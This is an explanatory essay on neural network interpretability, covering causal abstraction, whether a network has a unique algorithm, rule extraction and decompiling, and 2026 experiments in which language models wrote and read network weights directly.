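The researchers also use different tests. Tigges and colleagues removed all the weak activations together and found that the model still worked. Braun and colleagues consider this kind of evidence insufficient, and the six pieces for "her" are a good reason to agree with them. A stricter test of neurons would restore arbitrary combinations of the weak activations, including harmful ones, and check whether the predictions still held. Until neurons pass such a test, "the model needs only these neurons" means only that the model works when all the weak activations are removed together.

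### Finding a fact and changing it

Facts are a simpler case than rules, and researchers have been editing them for longer. In the 2022 Eiffel Tower experiment described earlier, Kevin Meng and colleagues located the layers that mattered for a fact, then edited one of them. Peter Hase and co-authors found in 2023 that locating a fact did not predict where best to edit it, so a successful edit may not show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

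This is possible because an edit can overrule an answer that the model puts together elsewhere. The emoticon edit is similar, since it left five of the six pieces unchanged. So whether an edit succeeds is poor evidence of whether the network stored the fact in the edited place.

More recent work suggests that facts are usually spread across many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is easy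 to describe, even though it helps the model recall two unrelated facts.

The 1990 argument may therefore not apply to language models like this one, because it covers only networks in which each memory is spread over many units and the individual units have no meaning. Here the memory is spread over many units, but each unit still has a meaning. Even so, deleting the neuron for "John" could not remove just one of the two facts, because both facts use it, much as several sentences share a word in Evans's invented language.

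Deleting knowledge is harder than changing an answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model's answers alone would not show which had happened.

### When a part is not a rule

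Researchers can separate out a part of the weights without knowing what rule it carries. One of the parts that Braun and his co-authors found is active on short stretches of text, apparently from one punctuation mark to another, but they couldn't work out which marks. This part may be as real as the one for emoticons, even though nobody has stated its rule.

Other pieces come with a short label, such as "emoticon starter tokens predicting the rest of the emoticon", but the label may not fully state the rule. A language model wrote many of these labels from examples, and the researchers noticed that some miss part of what the piece does. A label also usually describes when a piece is active, whereas a rule has to describe what happens as a result.

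The closest thing to a grammar rule in the study requires two pieces, one that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and one that responds to the word "it". Together they make the model look back from the verb to "it", as in "it is unusual". Neither piece does this alone, so the rule depends on their interaction. The pair also connects verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so "find the verb's subject" would be too precise a description of the rule.

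A rule can also be readable when no single part of the network carries it. Network A, for example, needs both hidden units to compute exclusive-or.

To get from parts to an algorithm, researchers need to know how each part's output depends on the others. The diagrams in the study of the 67-million-parameter model show how strongly one part influences another on a particular prompt. But Braun and colleagues point out that the diagrams don't give the function that relates the two, so researchers still have to run the original network to calculate the model's answer.

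## Is there one correct account of the algorithm a network runs?

Researchers who study a network's internals usually want to describe what it does as an algorithm, such as "add the angles" or "find the subject, then match the verb to it". To test such a description, they need a mapping from states of the network to states of the algorithm. If they can choose any mapping they like, the test may be too easy to pass. Philosophers raised the same problem much earlier, when they asked whether rocks and walls could count as running programs.

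### Can a rock run any program?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton without inputs. Such an automaton is a simple program with a limited number of states and a table of which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) restates the argument and replies to it.

Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, tick and tock, changing once a minute. Putnam assumed that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. Let s1 cover all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 those in the second, and so on up to s7. Define "tick" as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and "tock" as "s2, s4 or s6". Under this mapping, the rock alternates between tick and tock exactly as the automaton's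 table requires. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

Searle similarly claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If networks were like this, it would be true that a network adds angles, but every rival account would also be true.

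Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only a trace, the record of a single run. An automaton's table also specifies what would have happened from other states, and a system runs the automaton only if it would have followed the table in those cases too. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither tick nor tock. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the weaker claim that every open system at least implements the trace of a program over a limited period. Chalmers's account allows this, but someone studying a network needs more than a trace, because they want to know what the network would do with untried inputs.

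Chalmers then found a loophole in his own requirement. He imagines one machine that outputs 0 for every number, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. Suppose we give the first machine a recorder that stores every input so far. Each history of inputs now leaves it in a different physical state, so we can label each state with the state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs. (Spare settings on an added dial can stand for any states that the inputs never reach.) The labels would also be correct for inputs the machine never actually received. So under his requirement the first machine counts as testing for primes, although no part of it does so.

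To close the loophole, he required an automaton's state to have several components, each located in its own region of the physical system. The labels must also work for combinations of components that no normal run would produce. A few absurd systems still meet these requirements, but they have to grow enormously. One of his examples has three components and triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

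Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but he thought this would not help, because a physical state counts as computational only if someone interprets it that way. Chalmers accepts a weak version of this view. Most systems run more than one automaton, so an observer can choose which one to describe, but the accuracy of the description doesn't depend on the observer.

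### Causal abstraction

Nobody can put a rock back to 12:03 and try something else, but researchers can do this with a network. Causal abstraction is the theory of how to use such experiments to test a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that it covers many of the methods described earlier, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect it to the debate between Putnam and Chalmers. Their most general definition requires that

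τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it.

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation of some part. Then they run it on another input, the base, with that part set to the recorded value. They do the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of source and base pairs for which the outputs agree.

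### Testing networks A and B

The two exclusive-or networks from the beginning are small enough to test by hand:

A(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

B(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

Networks that compute XOR of two inputs, x1 and x2, might be running any of at least three algorithms. "OR and not AND" checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first condition is true and the second is false. "Parity of the count" counts the 1s and outputs 1 if the count is odd. "Either difference" computes "x1 and not x2" and "x2 and not x1", then outputs 1 if either is true.

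To test "OR and not AND" on A, let the first hidden unit stand for OR, with any positive value counting as true, and the second for AND. An output above 0.5 counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Four of the interchange interventions look like this:

| Base | Source | Unit taken from the source | A's output | Counts as | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Second | 1 − 2·1 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
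| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | First | 2 − 2·0 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Second | 2 − 2·0 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | First | 0 − 2·1 = −2 | 0 | 0 |

All the other pairs agree too, so the accuracy is 100%. In the last row, AND is true while OR is false, which no input can produce. Chalmers wanted an account to get unused combinations like this one right.

Network A can't be running the "either difference" algorithm, because its hidden activations are 1 and 0 for both (0,1) and (1,0), while "x1 and not x2" is true only for (1,0). No mapping, however contrived, can give one set of activations two different meanings. Network B's hidden activations are the same for (0,0) and (1,1), so it can't be computing OR, AND or the count, but "either difference" fits it. The two networks agree on all four inputs, like Quine's equivalent grammars, yet it is a definite fact that they run different algorithms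 at this level of detail.

"Parity of the count" also fits A if both hidden units together stand for the count: 0 and 0 for none, 1 and 0 for one, 2 and 1 for two. But this test is much easier to pass, because the intervention replaces the whole hidden layer and the network then gives the source's answer, as the algorithm does. Even "work out the answer, then copy it" passes this test for both A and B.

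The two accounts of A conflict only over what the first hidden unit stands for by itself. Otherwise they are compatible, because anyone who knows whether OR and AND are true also knows the count. In the second row of the table, A's output is 2, which matches "the count minus twice the AND", while "OR and not AND" predicts 1. A researcher who cares about the exact output should therefore say that the unit holds the count. Checking only whether the output is above 0.5 can't distinguish the accounts, because both predictions are above 0.5. The evidence rules out some accounts, but how many remain depends partly on how strictly the researcher compares outputs.

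### Tens of thousands of accounts

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many valid accounts an exhaustive search would find. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then searched for accounts in two directions.

A search of the network found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that give all the right answers when everything else is removed. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's units with logic gates that matched the activations, or about 45,500 labellings across all the circuits.

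One study started with only two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could represent each variable. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

The larger total is less alarming than it sounds. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues print all 24 labellings of one circuit. In two of these, one unit computes "not both inputs are 1" and another computes "neither input is 1". The two labellings differ only in whether a later unit computes "the first or the second of these" or just "the first". Those results would differ only if neither input were 1 and yet both were, which is impossible. The researchers checked the labels against ordinary runs, which cannot distinguish the two labellings, but forcing the two units into that impossible combination could.

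The results for algorithms are harder to explain away, because that test did use interventions. For the second network, the researchers tried 56 logical formulas for exclusive-or and found that four fitted. One of the four, "not (both or neither)", is "OR and not AND" with the negations moved around, so some of the remaining variety may be a matter of wording. But the differences in location are more than wording, because someone who thinks a certain unit carries AND would intervene in a different place from someone who thinks another unit does.

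Bigger networks had more accounts of the algorithm they ran. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer units free for each gate.

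This last result might offer some hope for large language models, which do many things at once. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last few layers, they still found 3,209 circuits. Nobody can run a complete search on a language model, so it is unclear which of the two effects is stronger there.

### Any network, any algorithm

In these searches, each variable had to correspond to particular units. Distributed alignment search loosens this requirement by first rotating the activations, so that any direction can stand for a variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the translation can be any reversible function.

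They proved that in this case every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, provided four further conditions hold. The conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer has a different activation pattern for each input, that for each possible output every layer has some setting that produces it, and that the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

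Networks A and B don't meet the second condition, since each gives two inputs the same hidden activations. That is why it was possible to rule out "either difference" for A under any mapping. But if we add the spare hidden unit from earlier, relu(x1 − x2) with an outgoing weight of 0, all four inputs have different hidden activations:

| Input | Hidden activations of A with the spare unit | "x1 and not x2" | "x2 and not x1" |
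|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | False | False |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | False | True |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | True | False |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1, 0 | False | False |

A free mapping can look up the values of B's variables in this table, but it must also handle interventions. Suppose the base is (0,1) and we take "x1 and not x2" from (1,0). Both variables are then true, so the algorithm answers 1. No input produces this combination, so we can assign it any unused activations that make the network answer 1, such as 1, 0 and 5. Each answer has infinitely many unused activations, so we can handle every intervention this way, and A counts as running B's algorithm under this mapping.

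This mapping works the same way as Chalmers's recorder. A memory of the inputs that plays no part in the computation, together with a long enough list of labels, makes the system fit an algorithm it doesn't use. Chalmers's remedy, which requires each variable to have its own units, also rules out this mapping. Both of B's variables have to distinguish (0,1) from (1,0), but only the spare unit does that, and it can be assigned to only one of them.

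Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find such mappings in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With another neural network as the mapping, accuracy was close to 100% in Pythia language models of every size they tried, including two that never learned the task. It was perfect even in models with random weights.

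The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases. But even a random network produces different activations for different sentences, so a powerful mapping can in effect do the task itself, by working out the order of the names and then choosing activations that lead to the right answer.

In practice, the mappings could not fit every algorithm. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms for this task. One of them, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, stayed at around 50% accuracy under every kind of mapping. Geiger and colleagues treat the difficulty of finding mappings as a general result of the study, but the other two algorithms in this experiment were easy to fit.

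### Parts that mislead

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows how trying to recognise an algorithm in a network's parts, without using a mapping, can fail. The networks in the paper learned to match brackets, a task in which "([])" is valid but "([)]" is not, because its brackets cross. The textbook method keeps the brackets that are still open in a pile called a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket has to match the top one and removes it.

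A two-layer transformer could do this by having each position attend to the bracket on top of the stack, a pattern researchers would easily recognise. But the attention patterns in trained transformers typically did not match it. The study proves that for a transformer with a simple enough first layer, perfect prediction at any length requires only a certain balance in the attention pattern. Attention patterns can meet this condition whether or not they look like a stack.

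A researcher who looks only at an attention pattern may wrongly conclude that the network has no good method. When the researchers changed the training to encourage balance, the transformers did better on longer strings. A description based on balance is less familiar than one based on a stack, but it fits more of the networks that work.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that a network's internals may often be disorderly even when its outputs are good. According to its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, ordinary training tends to split up information that belongs together, so that a network does the same job in several places. It also tends to tangle these pieces with others, so that behaviours which should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how, as a result, two networks that look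 the same when only observed can respond differently to an intervention.

Networks A and B do this on a small scale, since switching off the second hidden unit makes them wrong about different inputs. B also uses two units to represent the single fact that the inputs differ. The hypothesis is probably too strong as a claim about networks in general, since the modular addition networks described earlier became more orderly as they trained. Where it is true, the tidiest algorithm that matches a network's outputs will be a poor guide to what happens when part of the network changes.

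### Should researchers restrict the mapping?

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues is to ban contrived mappings, and most researchers already allow only linear ones, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as it should in a good test. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally.

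They call the problem a dilemma because networks may not store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, storing each symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. A linear test would miss this. As of 2025, they knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that was stored non-linearly, so considering only linear mappings may miss little in such models. Linearity is still an assumption about the network, and a researcher who reports that an algorithm fits should say that it fits under linear mappings.

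You can also test a method on something that can't contain the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard statistics identified parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. The mappings that fitted random Pythia models would fail this check. The check can't help choose between "OR and not AND" and "parity of the count", because both describe something that A really does.

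### Are simpler accounts more likely to be true?

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Geiger and colleagues give a reason why simplicity could be evidence about a network, and not just a convenience for the researcher. Learning systems that generalise well seem to favour compact solutions, so a short algorithm that fits may well resemble what training produced. But the bracket-matching transformers show that the method a person finds simplest may not be the one that training produces.

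Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity also could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask whether anyone should reject a completely different account because it needs one more unit. Symmetry can also make two accounts equally simple. Suppose that network A had two copies of its second hidden unit, each with an outgoing weight of −2. On the input (1,1) it would output 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, which still counts as 0. If we removed either copy, the output would be 0, which is still correct. We could therefore attribute AND to the first copy alone or to the second alone.

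An interchange intervention shows that both are wrong. With (1,1) as the base and (0,1) as the source, we replace only the first copy's value with its value from the source, which is 0. If that copy alone carried AND, the answer should change to 1. But the output is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, because the second copy still subtracts 2. Replacing only the second copy also gives 0. Replacing both gives 2, which counts as 1, so the two copies carry AND together. When a network has several pathways that are each enough for a behaviour, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends running more searching tests on the network before appealing to simplicity.

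### Testing an account on new inputs

A mapping that amounts to a long list of labels should fail on cases that are not on the list. Sutter and colleagues found this when they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and got low accuracy on sentences with entirely different names. Their theorem guarantees that some perfect mapping exists for the new sentences too, but not that anyone could learn it from the old ones. They suggest that the ability to generalise to new cases may distinguish an understanding of the network from memorised patterns.

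This test can help choose between accounts that have passed all the others. At (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 1. "The count minus twice the excess over 1" predicts this, because the inputs add up to 1, just as they do for (0,1). "OR and not AND" makes no prediction until someone decides whether an input of 0.5 counts as on. The counting account therefore covers more of what A does, although both are correct for bits.

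Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their answer. They compare two procedures for deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The first procedure checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second checks whether the first pair matches, but works out the final answer from all four objects at once, without checking the second pair separately. The second pair's result can still always be calculated from the first pair's result and the final answer. The second pair matches if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, or if the first pair doesn't match and the answer is no. With a suitable translation of interventions, the second procedure therefore counts as running the first.

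They are willing to accept this as a minimal sense of running an algorithm, because it gives a researcher complete control over the system in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think it is always a good explanation. Suppose a child succeeds with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell up from down. If the child really compares each pair, we can predict success with a pair of arrows as well, since the child only has to compare them in the same way. The contrived translation gives no reason to expect that success.

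This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that "the network runs this algorithm" is a very weak claim unless the mapping is natural for that network. Researchers usually want to make the stronger claim that the network uses the algorithm's variables when it deals with a new case.

### Several true descriptions

Some researchers see no need for a unique account. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If an account lets people predict and control a network, a pragmatist may not care that other accounts do too.

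*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some of this variety is unavoidable. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the number of algorithms researchers count depends on the level of description. Unless they fix a level, they can always choose one so coarse that it includes only the input and output, and then any two networks that compute the same function would count as running the same algorithm.

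*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how the answer can depend on researchers' choices and still be objective. Researchers first have to state which interventions' effects the account should predict, what kinds of account they will consider and how they will measure errors. No set of choices is uniquely correct. Once they have chosen, which accounts do best is a fact about the network, and if several are tied, the researchers should report all of them. Testing fewer interventions can't break a tie between perfect accounts, because each will still predict the remaining ones correctly.

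Someone who believes that each network has one true algorithm can accept all of this, since they would need evidence that singles it out anyway. The small networks suggest that this belief is partly right. Accounts at different levels of detail can all be true of A, but two accounts that predict different results for the same intervention can't both be true, and carrying out the intervention shows which is wrong. A language model has far too many possible interventions to try them all, so rival accounts may remain simply because nobody has thought of the experiment that would separate them.

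## Can a network's rule be written out as a program?

Before researchers can test whether a network runs a particular algorithm, they have to think of the algorithm. They could skip that step if they could decompile the network, that is, translate its weights into an ordinary program that does the same thing. Compiling a program into weights has proved much easier, and the most impressive decompiling so far has involved networks that were compiled from programs.

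### Querying a network or reading its weights

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks in the early 1990s. A 1995 survey by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle sorted the methods mainly by how much they used the network's internals. "Pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and find rules that fit its outputs for chosen inputs. "Decompositional" methods extract rules from the weights of individual units.

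TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, is a black-box method that builds a decision tree, a flow chart of tests on the input. It can run the network on invented inputs, so it isn't limited to the training data. For the exclusive-or networks A and B, a perfect tree would test whether x1 is 1 and then whether x2 is 1. That tree describes the function correctly, but it is the same for both networks, so it can't show that A counts and B subtracts.

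MofN, which Geoffrey Towell and Shavlik published in 1993, works out a unit's rule from its weights. Suppose a unit has four yes-or-no inputs with weights 4.1, 3.8, 4.1 and 0.2, and turns on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 6. MofN groups weights of similar size, replaces each weight with its group's average and drops any group too small to matter. This leaves three weights of 4. Two active inputs give 8 and one gives 4, so the unit's rule is "at least two of these three".

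Towell and Shavlik applied MofN to networks built from logical rules. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) describes how their system, KBANN, turned the rules into a network's layout and starting weights. Training then adjusted the weights, and MofN turned the trained network back into corrected rules. The rules were much easier to recover because the units had meanings before training began.

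### From recurrent networks to automata

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries some activations forward from each step to the next. Network B becomes recurrent if we use its previous output as x1 and the next bit as x2, starting from 0. For the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 its outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The output is always 1 after an odd number of 1s and 0 after an even number, so a table with two states describes the network completely:

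| Current state | If the next bit is 0 | If the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (activation 0) | Even | Odd |
| Odd (activation 1) | Odd | Even |

Such a table is a finite automaton. This one describes the algorithm the network uses as well as the function it computes, because its states correspond to the activations the network carries forward.

A trained network's activations would be less tidy, perhaps 0.03 or 0.06 for "even" and 0.94 or 0.97 for "odd". In the 1990s, C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues dealt with this by dividing each unit's range into equal intervals, which splits the space of activations into boxes, and treating all activations in the same box as one state. They ran the network on many strings, recorded which box followed which, and merged boxes that led to the same answers. A box that is too large may contain activations that lead to different answers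 later on, but making the boxes too small produces too many of them. Even two intervals per unit give about 10^30 boxes for 100 units.

In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav combined querying a network with examining its activations. They used Dana Angluin's procedure, in which a learning algorithm queries whether particular strings belong to a language, proposes an automaton, and receives either confirmation or a counterexample. Running a trained network on a string shows whether the network accepts it, but doesn't show whether a whole automaton is right. So Weiss and her co-authors compared the proposed automaton with a coarse grouping of the network's activations. Where the two classified a string differently, they ran the network on it. If the network's result differed from the automaton's, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and they refined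 it.

In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues automatically turned recurrent networks into finite-state machines, then searched for short formulas that reproduced the machines' tables. This produced working Python for 32 of the 62 small algorithmic tasks they tried.

### Tracr and the way back

Transformers don't carry a state from symbol to symbol as recurrent networks do, so an automaton is a poor match for them. RASP is a small programming language designed for the operations that transformers do have. A program in it can compute the share of symbols so far that are "x":

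is_x = (symbol == "x")

previous = all positions up to this one

share = average of is_x over previous

For "x a c x" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles such programs into the weights of a transformer. A step that handles each symbol separately becomes part of a feed-forward layer, and a step that averages over positions becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own directions in the activations, so variables don't interfere with one another. Lindner and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to test interpretability methods on networks whose algorithms are known.

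In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen trained a decompiler on pairs of RASP programs and the weights Tracr compiled from them. For more than 70% of new compiled networks, the decompiler wrote a program that computed the same function. An ordinary trained transformer isn't compiled from a RASP program, so no one could make such pairs for it.

Another approach is to restrict the network during training. Dan Friedman and colleagues did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), where each attention head can only read and write separate named variables. After training, a converter can turn the whole transformer into a Python program. But the conversion relies on this restriction, which ordinary transformers don't have.

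Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, also designed small networks for extraction, and they proved that the extracted rule was right. In one task, a network learns from examples which people in a family tree have a father. A program then calculates the range of values that each number in the trained network can take. The output always lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. A positive output means "true", so the network's rule is "there is someone who is x's father". The proof covers family trees of any size.

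This worked in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks, but each network had at most 12 hidden units. Proof was a stricter test than accuracy on held-out data. Six of the ten networks for the "sister" relation made no errors on that data, but only one passed the proof.

Training also may not find the program that a person would write. Lehmann cites earlier work showing that a very small network can run the Game of Life, a simulation with a few simple rules, without errors, but networks of the same size rarely learn to do so.

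### Weight-space programming

Until 2026, turning a program into weights took an exact compiler like Tracr or careful work by hand. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could do it. The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had no way to train a network. They gave it the weights of small networks as plain text, or asked it for the weights of new ones, and called this weight-space programming.

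| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game that each of four networks plays | Printed weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | Printed weights | 3 of 3 |
| Find the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models | Weights and Python | Correct for all three |
| Pick the language model that agrees with whatever its user suggests | Weights, without running either model | 0 of 4 attempts |
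| Repair a network that never gets a car over a ramp | Printed weights, one reply | Success in all 1,024 test runs |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | The game's rules and code, one reply | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
| Make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics | Weights, Python and 50 runs of the model on practice problems | From 7.9% to 48.1% on a standard test |

In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison argued that the post combined two questions that should be treated separately: what a language model can do by reading weights, and what it can do when it can also run code, as Astra could for Qwen.

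In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised the researchers for releasing every prompt and log, and he accepted the Breakout score, which they had measured over 1,000 games. But he pointed out that Astra had designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then compiled it into weights. He argued that this is a real ability but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training.

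The improvement to Qwen is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Qwen tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and Astra's edit mostly stopped this. Astra had traced the loops to one direction in the activations, written by two layers, and subtracted it from 0.016% of the weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same task. Claude changed the last step instead of those layers. It made Qwen's choice of words more random, and changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends Qwen's reasoning. Qwen's score rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Because two different edits produced much the same improvement, the success of either one doesn't show what caused the loops.

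### Repeating the Breakout experiment

The day after the post appeared, four researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to repeat its results. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report that Astra produced Breakout networks that scored 514, 550 and 307. Compared with the original report, Astra did slightly better on a second game, Asterix, and about half as well on a third, Seaquest.

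To test whether Astra was recalling a Breakout network from its training data, the researchers invented two versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. Astra's network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either. The networks Astra wrote for these versions averaged 515, so it was working from the game's code.

The comparison with training needs more caution, because the 25 points came from a standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), that Takehi and colleagues had probably not tuned well. Another group reported about 679 points for a tuned version of PPO, though its set-up may have differed.

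Goworek and colleagues then asked several models to write the same strategy both as Python and as weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. The new ability was therefore translating a strategy into weights, since earlier models could already write one in Python.

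Astra's Breakout network doesn't look like a trained one, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first hidden layer. Two of those six units detect the ball's direction. The other four compute which column the ball will come down in, allowing for bounces off the walls, and the second layer then steers the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks because nothing connects them to its decisions.

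### From weights back to Python

The researchers suspected that such a network was really a program, so they asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, to translate it into Python. Each worked separately, using the weights, the architecture and the game's code. They were allowed to analyse the weights with Python, but not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra took about four minutes and Claude about six.

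Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, both programs and the network averaged 502.9 points. The two models' descriptions of what each unit does matched each other and the design notes that Astra had written with the network. In a further test, the researchers gave the models no information about the game. The models still identified the inputs as a 10-by-10 grid, and their programs again matched the network.

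This is decompiling in the full sense, because the programs give the steps as well as the outputs and are much shorter than a list of cases. The models also decompiled three other written networks. Two of them played very badly, and their programs reproduced the bad play in every state tested. If the models had simply written a sensible Breakout program, it would have played better than those two networks.

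Whether a program matches a network can depend on which inputs are considered. In Astra's network, the units that make the decisions have weights of 200 to 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off. Its program matches the network even on boards that can't occur in the game. The decision units in Claude's Breakout network have weights of only 3 and −3, and the rules extracted from it are exact only for boards that can occur. Similarly, exclusive-or describes A and B exactly for bits but not for (0.5, 0.5).

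### Why compiled networks are easy to decompile

Astra wrote the Breakout network by starting from a short program and giving each unit one step of it, so the decompiler only had to recover a program that was certain to exist. A trained network might not correspond to any short program.

One of Kundu's examples shows how a rule becomes a weight. In MountainCar, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A good rule is to push in the direction the car is already moving. Claude put this into a hidden unit that computes

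tanh(1000v)

where v is the car's velocity and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At a velocity of 0.005 the unit gives tanh(5), or 0.9999, and at −0.005 it gives −0.9999. Later weights use this value to raise the score for pushing one way and lower the score for pushing the other. Anyone who sees an isolated weight of 1,000 on the velocity can guess that the unit is a test for its sign. Nearly all the weights in the PPO network that Goworek and colleagues examined were non-zero, with a median size of 0.08, and no single one gives anything away like this.

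Kundu found that every network Claude wrote or repaired in one reply ran a textbook controller. For the repairs, Kundu gave Claude two trained networks that had got stuck, one for MountainCar and one for landing a spacecraft, and collected ten edits. In nine of them, Claude disconnected the trained units and ran the textbook controller in their place. Claude correctly diagnosed what was wrong, but it didn't need to understand the trained units to replace them.

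Lehmann tested nine language models on 20 unpublished games. When the strongest models designed their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. He calls such networks "programs in network form". His rules encouraged this style by forbidding the models to fit weights to data or search for them. Ordinary programs written by the same models, with the same limits on loops, solved 91% of the episodes, while the networks solved 79%. In another part of the study, Lehmann added small random changes to written weights, about as large as those PPO makes in its first update, and the networks lost most of their ability to play.

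### Digits have no simple program

A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but no one has a short list of rules for recognising handwriting. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra for a network that classifies handwritten digits, again in one reply and without any images. Astra's three networks classified an average of 49.6% of the test images correctly. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same size gives 96.7%.

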